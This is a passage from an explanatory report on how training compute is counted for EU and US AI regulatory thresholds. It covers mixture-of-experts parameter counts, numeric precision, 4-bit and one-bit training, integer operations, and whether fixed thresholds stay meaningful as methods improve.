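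The choice of method has no legal effect for this model, because every figure is about four to five times the EU threshold and less than half the US threshold.

### DeepSeek-V3 and active parameters

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token. One additional expert processes every token. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Unselected experts perform no operations for that token in either pass, so P in the formula has to be the number of active parameters.

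DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The two parameter counts give

- active parameters: 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24
- total parameters: 6 × 671 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 6.0 × 10^25

Counting only active parameters gives a total of a third of the EU's threshold, while wrongly counting all parameters gives six times the threshold. The same mistake is possible with any model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, estimates 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Trinity Large, which has 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25.

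The Commission's version of the formula defines P as the total number of parameters, but the guidelines offer it only for "some dense" large language models. For other models, providers must multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which depend on the number of active parameters. The annex on training compute doesn't mention active parameters or mixture-of-experts models, so a provider who overlooks the condition and uses the formula for a mixture-of-experts model could easily overstate its training compute.

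Erben and colleagues tell providers to count only active parameters, but in their formula for partly frozen models, (2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × D, "active" has to mean "trainable". Applying the formula to DeepSeek-V3 with the usual meaning of "active" would give 4.1 × 10^25 operations, about 12 times the correct figure.

Zeros within a weight matrix raise a similar problem. For models trained with Nvidia's 2:4 pattern, in which half the weights are zero, Erben and colleagues count only the operations on the other half. They say a hardware-based estimate should use the corresponding peak speed. If a developer takes this to mean the data sheet's "with sparsity" figure, which is double the figure without sparsity, the hardware-based total can be twice the architecture-based one.

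### How precision enters by mistake

The architecture-based count doesn't depend on precision, because training the model takes the same multiplications and additions in FP8 as in BF16. Precision affects only the hardware-based method, where it changes the peak speed, H.

DeepSeek used FP8 for most of V3's matrix multiplication. Pre-training, the main phase of training, took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips, which have the same low-precision speed as the H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the developers' paper on their hardware, reports 385 TFLOP/s per chip, or an MFU of 38.9 per cent. The paper measures this against the BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, even though the training ran mostly in FP8. Measured against the FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s, the same speed is an MFU of 19.5 per cent. Either pair gives the same total:

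- BF16: 2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.389 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24
- FP8: 2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.195 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

The error arises when an outsider assumes a utilisation instead of measuring it. At 40 per cent utilisation, the BF16 peak gives an estimate of 3.8 × 10^24 operations and the FP8 peak gives 7.6 × 10^24. The 40 per cent figure comes from runs that developers measured against the BF16 peak, so it is too high to use with the FP8 peak.

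The next table compares the estimates for V3's pre-training.

| Calculation | Total FLOP | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 6PD, active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Detailed count per token × tokens | 3.7 × 10^24 | 37% |
| Chip-hours, BF16 peak, measured MFU | 3.7 × 10^24 | 37% |
| Chip-hours, BF16 peak, assumed 40% | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Chip-hours, FP8 peak, assumed 40% | 7.6 × 10^24 | 76% |
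| Chip-hours, FP8 peak, assumed 50% | 9.5 × 10^24 | 95% |
| 6PD, total parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 | 600% |

With the FP8 peak and the 50 per cent utilisation from the Commission's examples, V3 falls just short of the threshold. At 60 per cent, the top of Erben and colleagues' range, V3 would exceed it. They nevertheless recommend using the peak for the smallest number format when jobs at different precisions share the same chips, because they prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

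For older models, even the developer's choice of precision can be unknown. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one V100. Its developers didn't state the precision or whether they used the chip's tensor cores, and that uncertainty alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

The total also depends, to a lesser extent, on how attention is counted. Each token in V3 can draw only on earlier tokens, so the model needs only about half of the table that compares every token with every other. Some software conventions count the whole table, which raises the MFU in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* from 38.9 to 43.7 per cent and the run's total from 3.7 to 4.1 × 10^24 operations. A developer should therefore state which convention its MFU follows, as the DeepSeek paper does.

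### How well the two methods agree

The detailed count and the hardware-based estimate for V3 agree almost exactly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The developers calculate MFU by multiplying the operations each token requires, about 250 billion for V3, by the number of tokens each chip processes per second, then dividing by the chip's peak. Multiplying that MFU by the peak and the chip-hours therefore reuses the same count per token. The match shows that the reported hours and tokens are consistent, but it can't reveal an error in the count per token.

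Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers disclosed enough information to use both. On average, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A regression of one on the other had an R² of 0.897, where 1 would mean all the points lay on a straight line.

The R² is a poor guide to cases near a threshold. Training compute in Epoch AI's database spans many orders of magnitude, so points can lie close to a line even if a model's two estimates differ by a factor of two. A factor of 1.4 is enough to put a run at 8 × 10^24 by one method and 1.1 × 10^25 by the other. The 23 models are also unusually well documented. When Epoch AI has to estimate some of the inputs, even its highest confidence rating, "Confident", allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction.

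One of the Commission's examples may show a much larger gap. Its "Model H" is a one-billion-parameter language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours. Assuming 50 per cent utilisation, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines don't name the model, but the details match Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. *UberWeb* lists that model with 9 trillion training tokens, for which 6PD gives 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

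If they are the same model, the estimates differ by a factor of 12, and the criterion of 10^23 for general-purpose models lies between them. Either the chips ran at about 4 per cent of their peak, or many of the hours were used for work that 6PD doesn't include. Model H has the highest total of the eight examples that the Commission used to justify the criterion.

Erben and colleagues suggest taking the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product). When one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is within a factor of 1.18 of both. But if the gap comes from a badly wrong utilisation figure, averaging reduces the error without removing it. For Model H the mean would be 1.9 × 10^23, still 3.5 times the architecture-based figure.

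Researchers disagree about which method to prefer. Epoch AI counts operations whenever it has enough information, because hardware-based estimates usually depend on an assumed utilisation. Sevilla and colleagues also consider operation counts more accurate in general, though they find hardware-based estimates easier for complicated architectures. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based method for regulators because it works with any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal the size of their model or dataset.

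The disagreement arises partly because the parties doing the calculation have different information. A developer knows the number of active parameters and tokens, so it has little reason to estimate compute from the chips. A regulator or cloud provider may know only which chips were used and for how many hours. The accuracy of its estimate is then limited by the utilisation figure, which it would have to assume or get from the developer.

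### Why generating text takes so much chip time

Utilisation is especially hard to estimate for reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Generating each token of an answer takes only a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per active parameter, but it uses the chip much less efficiently than training does.

Memory speed limits a chip that generates text, as the comparison of the H20 and the H100 showed, because the model must finish one token before starting the next. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once.

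A chip generating many answers at once can read the weights once per step for all of them, but for every new token it must also reread that answer's key-value cache, which stores attention data from earlier tokens. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes of cache per token, so an answer of 10,000 tokens has a cache of about 5.2 gigabytes. Attention performs about 16 operations on each byte of that cache, while an H100 needs about 295 operations per byte to reach its BF16 peak. Generating more answers at once doesn't raise the number of operations per byte, because each answer has its own cache. DeepSeek designed V3 to need only 70 kilobytes per token, partly for this reason.

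Measurements from DeepSeek's public service show the effect. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that an H800 running V3 or R1 reads 4,026 uncached prompt tokens per second but generates only 1,850. R1 is a reasoning model with the same architecture as V3. The table compares these rates with training, using 250 billion FLOP per token for training and 74 billion for reading and generating. The 74 billion figure, used in the last two rows, leaves out attention.

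| Activity | Tokens per second per H800 | TFLOP/s | Share of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training V3 | about 1,540 | 385 | 39% |
| Reading prompts | 4,026 | 298 | 30% |
| Generating text | 1,850 | 137 | 14% |

If a developer generates each token once and trains on it once at these speeds, generation accounts for 23 per cent of the operations but 45 per cent of the chip time, and average utilisation is about 28 per cent. Applying the 39 per cent utilisation from pre-training to the whole phase would overstate its operations by about 40 per cent.

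Utilisation in reinforcement learning could be lower than these figures, which come from a public service, because answers vary in length and chips can sit idle until the longest one is complete. There is little public evidence on this. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared details of its training methods.

The architecture-based method has the opposite problem, because 6PD covers only the tokens the model trains on. If the rule also counts generation, the developer has to add 2 FLOP per active parameter for every generated token:

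C ≈ 6 × P × (tokens trained on) + 2 × P × (tokens generated)

When the model trains once on every token it generates, 6PD alone leaves out a quarter of the total. The omitted share is larger when the developer discards most of the answers. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to train on it, so a count of the training passes alone would leave out more than 99 per cent of the operations.

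## Whether operations at every precision should count equally

The European Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision", whichever estimation method they use (paragraph 125 of its guidelines). Multiplying two 4-bit numbers therefore counts as much as multiplying two 16-bit ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, gives the same advice in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute and extends it to integer operations. Erben and colleagues also recommend equal counting in their guidance for regulators.

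The argument for equal counting has three steps:

1. A training threshold stands in for a model's capability, which nobody can measure before the model exists.
2. With the same number of operations, training at lower precision produces a model that is almost as capable.
3. Precision should therefore not change the count.

Experiments can test only one step of the argument, the claim about capability. Erben and colleagues write that a model trained in FP32 is only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same number of operations, but they cite no experiment. Few developers would dispute this claim, or even the same claim about 8-bit training. FP8 training is now widely adopted, according to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), and DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplication in FP8. Training in 4 bits is a harder test of the claim.

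### How training in 4 bits works

An FP4 number can take only 15 values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. NVIDIA's version of the format, NVFP4, compensates for this by dividing a matrix into blocks of 16 numbers and giving each block its own scale factor, stored in FP8. Another scale factor, stored in FP32, applies to the whole matrix.

If the largest number in a block is 0.03, the software sets the scale to 0.03 ÷ 6 = 0.005, so that the largest number becomes 6. A value of 0.012 in the same block becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2 and represents 0.010. A value of 0.001 becomes 0.2, which rounds to 0.

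Such losses harm the gradients most. These are the numbers that show how each weight should change, and small errors in the same direction add up over a long training run. NVIDIA therefore rounds gradients up or down at random. The 0.2 in the example becomes 0.5 40 per cent of the time and 0 the other 60 per cent, so it is still 0.2 on average.

NVIDIA's method has three other parts. It mixes the numbers in part of the backward pass, so that one very large value doesn't push its neighbours to zero. It uses the same 4-bit copy of each weight in the forward and backward passes. It also keeps about 15 per cent of the network's layers in BF16, mostly at the end. When NVIDIA removed any one of these parts, or the random rounding, while training a 12-billion-parameter model, the model learned less well.

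A "4-bit" training run contains operations at several precisions. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the language model of that name uses NVFP4, a 4-bit format, for most of its large matrix products, an 8-bit format for one type of layer, and BF16, a 16-bit format, for the attention projections, the embeddings and the last 15 per cent of the network.

### What the experiments found

Researchers usually compare training methods by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. NVIDIA trained its 12-billion-parameter model once in FP4 and once in FP8. NVIDIA's white paper on its Nemotron 3 models (2025) compares FP4 with BF16 on a mixture-of-experts model. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) tested an improved method on two more models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest run so far.

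The table shows how much higher the loss was with 4-bit training. The totals are 6 × active parameters × tokens.

| Source | Active parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 12B model | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | FP8 | under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% at the end |
| NVIDIA, white paper | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 | BF16 | under 0.6% |
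| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 3.2 billion | 1 trillion | 1.9 × 10^22 | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 | short BF16 segments | under 0.4% on average |

The 12-billion-parameter model did about as well on benchmarks after 4-bit training as after 8-bit training. With 4-bit training, it scored 62.58 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62 with 8-bit training. It scored 86.9 compared with 86.2 on mathematics, and 56.7 compared with 59.5 on coding, though NVIDIA suspects the coding gap is noise.

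That explanation is plausible. Agrusa and colleagues trained each of their models three times with the same method, and the coding scores varied by about 6 per cent between runs, compared with a coding gap of about 5 per cent in NVIDIA's test. Many benchmarks are too noisy to show a small difference in capability. The loss varied by less than 0.07 per cent, so the loss gaps in the table are real.

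The Ultra result is weaker evidence than the others because NVIDIA did not train a second copy of the model in BF16 from the start. Instead, it copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched the copies to BF16 and trained each on another 74 billion tokens, about 0.4 per cent of the whole run. NVIDIA treats this as a proxy for a full BF16 run, since earlier work had found that such a switch recovers most of the lost accuracy.

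When the last of these tests ended, the gap was only 0.03 per cent, but training had already begun to diverge, meaning the loss was rising instead of falling. It also diverged in BF16, so switching to higher precision did not fix the problem.

NVIDIA tried something similar with Nemotron 3 Super, which has 12 billion active parameters and trained on 25 trillion tokens, or about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. After 19 trillion tokens, the company switched a copy to 8 bits and trained it on another 1.6 trillion. The loss improved, but no benchmark showed a lasting gain, so NVIDIA used the 4-bit method for the entire final run.

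### Where lower precision costs more

Training fails if a developer puts every large matrix product into FP4. NVIDIA found this with its own method, and Agrusa and colleagues found it with their improved one. Their 8-billion-parameter model trained normally for about 300 billion tokens before it diverged. This failure matters more to developers than to regulators, because nobody is likely to release a model from a failed run.

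Successful runs raise a more important problem for equal counting, because closing even a small gap in loss can take many operations. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and in MXFP4, another 4-bit format with larger blocks and less exact scale factors. Compared with BF16, the loss was about 1.5 per cent higher with NVFP4 and 2.5 per cent higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 run needed 36 per cent more tokens, and therefore 36 per cent more operations, to match the NVFP4 run's loss.

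If closing the remaining 1.5-point gap in loss takes the same 1.36-fold increase in operations per point, the NVFP4 run would need 1.36^1.5, or about 1.6, times as many operations as a BF16 run to reach the same loss. Each 4-bit operation would then be worth about 0.63 of a BF16 operation. This rough estimate extrapolates from one small model, and each further point probably takes a larger increase than the last. But Agrusa and colleagues have since reduced the gap on a model of this size.

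Earlier research was more pessimistic about very low precision. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) used models of 220 million to 1.6 billion parameters to predict how precision affects loss. It concluded that training below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large to keep the loss on the same trend. *QuEST* (2025) improved on those results with a method that trains stably even with 1-bit weights and activations. Its formula treats low precision as a loss of parameters:

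loss = A × (N × e)^−α + B × D^−β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and e the share of parameters that effectively counts at a given precision. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. *QuEST* found the best trade-off at about 4 bits.

The penalty may also depend on the length of the run. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) predicts that the most efficient precision rises with the amount of training data. In Nemotron 3 Super, a possible sign of the penalty is that the share of parameters with zero gradients had grown to 7 per cent by the end of the run. In a test on a smaller model, 4-bit training produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16.

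*Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a theoretical study, finds that low precision need not put a lower limit on a model's error if the model's width and the training time both grow. But it also finds that where rounding happens in the calculation changes how fast the error falls as compute grows. If large language models behave the same way, the value of a 4-bit operation relative to a 16-bit one changes with the size of the run, and no fixed conversion rate would be right for every model.

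NVIDIA ran all the largest experiments, and it sells the chips that make 4-bit training fast. Agrusa and colleagues include researchers from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat, but most work for NVIDIA. The largest run in the table used two thirds of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and about a fifteenth of the American states' 10^26. The comparisons also cover only pre-training, so it is less clear how much 4-bit arithmetic worsens the results of reinforcement learning.

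### The case for weighting operations

The alternative to equal counting is to weight each operation by its bit length, its energy use or the hardware time it takes. Researchers who study scaling laws already do this when they compare costs. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training*, for example, defines the cost of a run as

C = k × (P + b) × N × D

where P is the cost per parameter, which depends on precision, b is the extra cost of handling scale factors, and k is a constant. Total processing performance, the US export measure, uses bit length in a similar way for chips. A training threshold could count a BF16 operation as 1, an FP8 operation as 0.5 and an FP4 operation as 0.25.

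The argument for weighting operations by precision is that it keeps the cost of reaching a threshold steady. Halving the precision roughly doubles a cluster's speed, so without weights, a developer who moves to lower precision can cross a threshold without spending more.

The next table shows the total operations for two clusters of B200s that train for 30 days at 40 per cent of the dense peak.

| Format | 4,000 B200s | 40,000 B200s |
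|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.3 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| FP8 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| FP4, with 15% of operations in BF16 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| FP4 throughout | 3.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^26 |

In BF16, the smaller cluster stays just below the EU's threshold and the larger one just below the American threshold, but each crosses its threshold in FP8 or FP4. At these speeds, a developer needs 3.1 million chip-hours to reach 10^25 operations in BF16, 1.5 million in FP8 and 0.8 million in FP4. If operations were weighted by bit length, the smaller cluster's total would be 9.3 × 10^24 at every precision and the larger cluster's would be 9.3 × 10^25.

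The gains in practice are smaller than the table suggests. The 15 per cent of operations that remain in BF16 take up about 40 per cent of the time, so the partly FP4 run performs 2.8 times as many operations as the BF16 run in the same time, not four times as many. Utilisation can also fall. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in FP8, but its chips ran at about the same speed as Meta's did in BF16, on chips with the same peak speed. The two models and their networks differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of FP8, but a developer can't count on FP8 to double its speed.

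### What the extra operations buy

One argument for equal counting is that the extra operations should count if they make the model more capable. We can test this with the rough estimate of 0.63 for NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter test. That run also kept about 15 per cent of the model in BF16, so at the speeds in the table it would perform 2.8 times as many operations as a BF16 run on the same budget. Those operations would be equivalent to about 1.7 times as much BF16 training (2.8 × 0.63).

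On this estimate, neither rule is accurate. Equal counting would overstate the training by a factor of about 1.6, and weighting by bit length would understate it by a factor of about 1.7. Equal counting is more accurate when the loss gap is smaller. With Ultra's gap of 0.4 per cent, it would overstate the training by a factor of about 1.1, while weighting would understate it by about 2.4. Even if each point of loss corresponded to twice as much compute at that scale, equal counting would still be closer, overstating by a factor of 1.3 while weighting would understate by 2.2.

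The choice also depends on the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues give several reasons to use training compute, including that it tracks capability and that it tracks cost, which focuses regulation on the developers with the most resources. A threshold meant to spare small companies would work better if it weighted operations by hardware time. The $100 million cost test in the first version of New York's RAISE Act did something similar. The EU's threshold creates a presumption of "high impact capabilities", so equal counting suits it better.

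Weighting operations by precision would also reward developers for using lower-precision formats. A company close to a threshold could switch from BF16 to FP4 and perform up to four times as many operations without reporting a higher total. If all operations counted equally, switching would still save money but wouldn't reduce the reported total.

A weighted count is also harder to define. Chips multiply FP4 numbers but add up the products in FP32. Scale factors raise the storage per number from 4 bits to 4.5 in NVFP4 and 4.25 in MXFP4. In NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter experiment, the software rounded numbers to FP4 values but the chips multiplied them in BF16, as NVIDIA explains in its later white paper. Treating those multiplications as 4-bit rather than 16-bit changes their weighted total by a factor of four but doesn't affect an equal count.

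### One-bit weights

The two rules differ much more for BitNet, a 2023 model design in which each weight is either +1 or −1. Multiplying by such a weight only keeps or reverses the input's sign, so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. For example, with weights of +1, −1, −1 and +1 and inputs of 2, 5, 7 and 1, the result is 2 − 5 − 7 + 1 = −9.

Erben and colleagues use energy consumption to estimate the effect. They calculate from the BitNet paper's figures for a 30-billion-parameter model on 7-nanometre chips that BitNet's multiplications and additions use 38.3 times less energy than an ordinary FP16 model's. They divide the 6 in the usual formula, 6PD, by 38.3 and suggest that the count could fall to about 0.16PD.

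This conflicts with the annex to their own study, which says that operations should count equally at every precision. The 0.16 measures energy, expressed in FP16 operations, rather than the number of operations. The same conversion would also reduce the count for FP8, which the annex rules out.

The paper's main text recommends calculating the "actual operations performed", which is consistent with the annex, so the conflict comes from the energy conversion. The conversion has other weaknesses. The paper's footnote describes 0.16PD as an estimate for running a finished model, although the 6 used to derive it applies to training. The paper also reports energy savings of 8.8 to 38.8 times, which would put the factor anywhere from 0.68 to 0.15.

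Counting the actual operations gives a much smaller reduction. Limiting weights to +1 and −1 removes two of the usual six operations per parameter per token: multiplying the weight by its input in the forward pass, and multiplying the weight by the gradient of its output in the backward pass. The multiplication of the input by that gradient remains, because neither number is limited to +1 and −1. This leaves 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 operations, for a total of 4PD.

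The table applies each approach to a BitNet model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, assuming 16-bit inputs and gradients.

| Approach | Formula | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Equal counting, every multiply-add as two operations | 6PD | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Equal counting, without the multiplications that disappear | 4PD | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Weighted by the bit length of the weights | 2.25PD | 4.5 × 10^24 |
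| Weighted by energy | 0.16PD | 3.2 × 10^23 |

Only the first approach puts the model above the EU's threshold. With the energy formula, a model of this size would need 625 trillion tokens to reach 10^25. The result of weighting by bit length depends on whether the rule counts the 1 bit of the model weight or the 16 bits of its input. Using the longer of the two would bring the total back to 1.2 × 10^25.

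Counting operations equally at every precision also leaves some doubt about the total, which depends on whether the chips skip the multiplications. On chips built for ordinary matrix products, a developer might store +1 and −1 in a standard format and multiply as usual, which takes the full 6PD operations. Counting every multiply-add as two operations, even when one only changes a sign, would give the same total whether or not the chips skip the multiplications.

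That rule would probably overstate how capable a BitNet model is, since the scaling laws suggest that an operation at one bit contributes much less than one at four bits. In the EU, a provider could contest the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities, but the American state laws give a developer no similar way to argue that its operations contributed less.

### Integer training and the word "floating-point"

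Counting operations equally at every precision leaves unclear whether integer operations count toward the threshold. The Commission's paragraph refers to "all operations", but the AI Act's threshold covers only floating-point operations. The H100's peak speed is the same in INT8 as in FP8, so a developer could switch from FP8 to INT8 on that chip without losing any theoretical speed.

Researchers have already developed ways to train with integers. Agrusa and colleagues list two INT8 methods, SwitchBack and Jetfire, among the work that has made 8-bit training of transformers more practical. They also cite research on 4-bit integers.

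Suppose a training run uses 2 × 10^25 operations, 98 per cent of them in integer matrix multiplication. All of the run's operations count under the American wording, but a literal reading of the EU's wording includes only the 4 × 10^23 outside that multiplication, or 4 per cent of the EU's threshold.

Relying on that reading would be risky for a provider. The Act's definition covers any mathematical operation "involving floating-point numbers". In a typical INT8 method, the software starts with floating-point weights, multiplies integer copies of them and uses floating-point scale factors to convert the results back. The Commission could argue that the whole calculation involves floating-point numbers, though the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say. The Commission could also designate the model as posing a systemic risk even if its total compute is below the threshold.

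Legislators could avoid the dispute by dropping "floating-point" and writing "operations", much as New York did in the first version of its act with "computational operations". The Frontier Model Forum recommends counting all numerical operations equally, whether "floating point or integer". But "operations" alone could also include the integer arithmetic that a program uses to find data in memory. A narrower wording would cover additions and multiplications on a model's weights, inputs and gradients, in any number format.

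## Whether a fixed threshold keeps picking out the intended models

A compute threshold has to be robust in two ways. Honest developers who count the same run by different methods should get nearly the same total, and the models above the threshold should be the ones legislators wanted to cover, even years later. Clear rules on precision and integer operations help only with the first. A law with a perfect counting rule would still fail if developers could build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the operations.

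Keeping a threshold up to date with the technology is usually harder than deciding how to count compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, note that the compute used for large training runs grows about fourfold a year, and conclude that the exact method of counting is not critical. Two estimates of the same run differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which equals about three months of growth at that rate. The European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten, which equals about 20 months.

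### The argument for training compute

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the best measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a closer look. Their case has four main premises:

1. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm.
2. A developer can estimate the compute before training and knows it before release.
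3. Outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out chips, can check the figure without seeing trade secrets.
4. Compute costs money, so a threshold spares small developers.

They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. In their view, crossing a threshold should trigger notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards the developer needs.

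### Compute and capability

The link between compute and risk has three steps: more compute lowers a model's loss, lower loss brings greater capability, and greater capability brings greater risk. The evidence is strongest for the first step. Erben and colleagues reproduce Epoch AI's data on 231 language models, in which models trained with more compute tend to predict text better. But they report that compute correlates only weakly with average performance over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This is awkward for regulators because they worry about specific abilities, such as hacking.

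Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is changing too fast for a fixed threshold. One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, which easily outperforms Falcon 180B with about a twentieth of the parameters. The smaller model was trained on much more text, however, so it used about a fifth of the compute. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon 180B, and 6PD gives about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 8B with 15 trillion tokens.

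Hooker finds the same pattern on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Over two years, more and more models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion. She credits better data, better training techniques and extra computation when a model answers, all of which can improve a model without adding much to its training compute.

Hooker's examples are much stronger evidence against keeping a threshold fixed for years than they are that compute has stopped mattering. Falcon 180B came out in September 2023 and Llama 3 8B in April 2024, so comparing them partly measures seven months of progress in methods. A developer that adds compute while keeping its methods the same normally gets a better model, as Heim and Koessler claim.

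Gupta and colleagues object that small models can match large ones at specific tasks with the right data. UniLSeg, an image model with 170 million parameters, scores 81.7 on a test of outlining objects in pictures, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scores 73.4. This skill could help a military choose targets. However, most of this evidence comes from specialised vision models, which rules for general-purpose models don't try to cover. Heim and Koessler would leave many low-compute dangers to other regulation. The revoked US executive order addressed one such danger by setting a lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences.

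### Reasoning training and tools

Some operations improve a model far more than others. In an article written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI (2025) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a version of o1 with further training in step-by-step reasoning and more time to answer. The score rises from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics test.

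Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. If GPT-4o used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates elsewhere, the extra training would bring the total to at most about 4.2 × 10^25. The extra training would not push the model across either the EU or the American threshold, despite the large gain in ability.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Part of the gain comes from the longer thinking time, which uses no training compute. Epoch AI's best guess is also that o1 was built on GPT-4o, but this is unconfirmed. DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides clearer evidence, because its base model is known. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 per cent during reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

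A new flagship model can use less training compute than an older one. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, because the company focused more on reasoning training and less on building a larger base model.

Epoch AI raises two further issues. Many compute totals omit work such as training a large model to teach a smaller one. A finished model can also do more once a company connects it to tools such as a web browser or a coding environment. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes Claude much better at programming without any further training.

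Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, arguing that scaling laws describe it and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent. But they also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training has since grown about tenfold every three to five months, so it could soon make up most of the total in leading models. Leaving it out would then miss most of the training compute, but adding it to pre-training would combine operations with very different effects.

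### How fast training methods improve

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations each year. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold, mainly because they measure different things. Low estimates usually track the compute needed to reach a given pre-training loss. High estimates track the smallest training run that matches an earlier model's benchmark scores, so they also include gains from post-training and from learning from a stronger model's output.

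How long a fixed threshold keeps picking out the intended models depends heavily on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Developers can reach the same capability with 10^25 FLOP after about 25 months if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, and in less than seven months if it falls by a factor of 60.

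Heim and Koessler expect efficiency to improve gradually, which would leave regulators time to adjust. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, later wrote that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to be sudden and that experiments to measure efficiency at the scale of the largest models are too expensive to run. A regulator may therefore learn that its threshold is too high only after someone has trained a capable model with less compute.

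Epoch AI doubts that revising the threshold would be enough on its own. Governments could update it periodically if only pre-training methods were improving, but developers are also changing which kinds of training they use, and nobody knows well how each kind or combination affects capability.

### What a regulator learns in advance

A regulator can learn from an early compute figure that a large run is coming, but not what the model will be able to do. Hooker argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. If so, nobody can tell whether 10^25 or 10^26 is the right threshold, and she finds no justification for either number in the policies that use them.

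Heim and Koessler's best reply is that better measures come too late. Capability tests need a finished or nearly finished model, and the number of users is unknown before release. The EU's procedure relies on knowing compute in advance. *Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

Most large developers keep their training compute secret, so Epoch AI often infers it from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.2. The method also assumes that compute and capability are correlated, so its results can't serve as independent evidence that they are. Heim and Koessler instead envision a cloud company or regulator checking compute using actual records of chip use.

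A fixed threshold also becomes less reliable at sparing small developers over time, because better chips and methods mean that companies with less money can cross it. Heim and Koessler count this as a reason to raise a threshold, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

### Compute as a first filter

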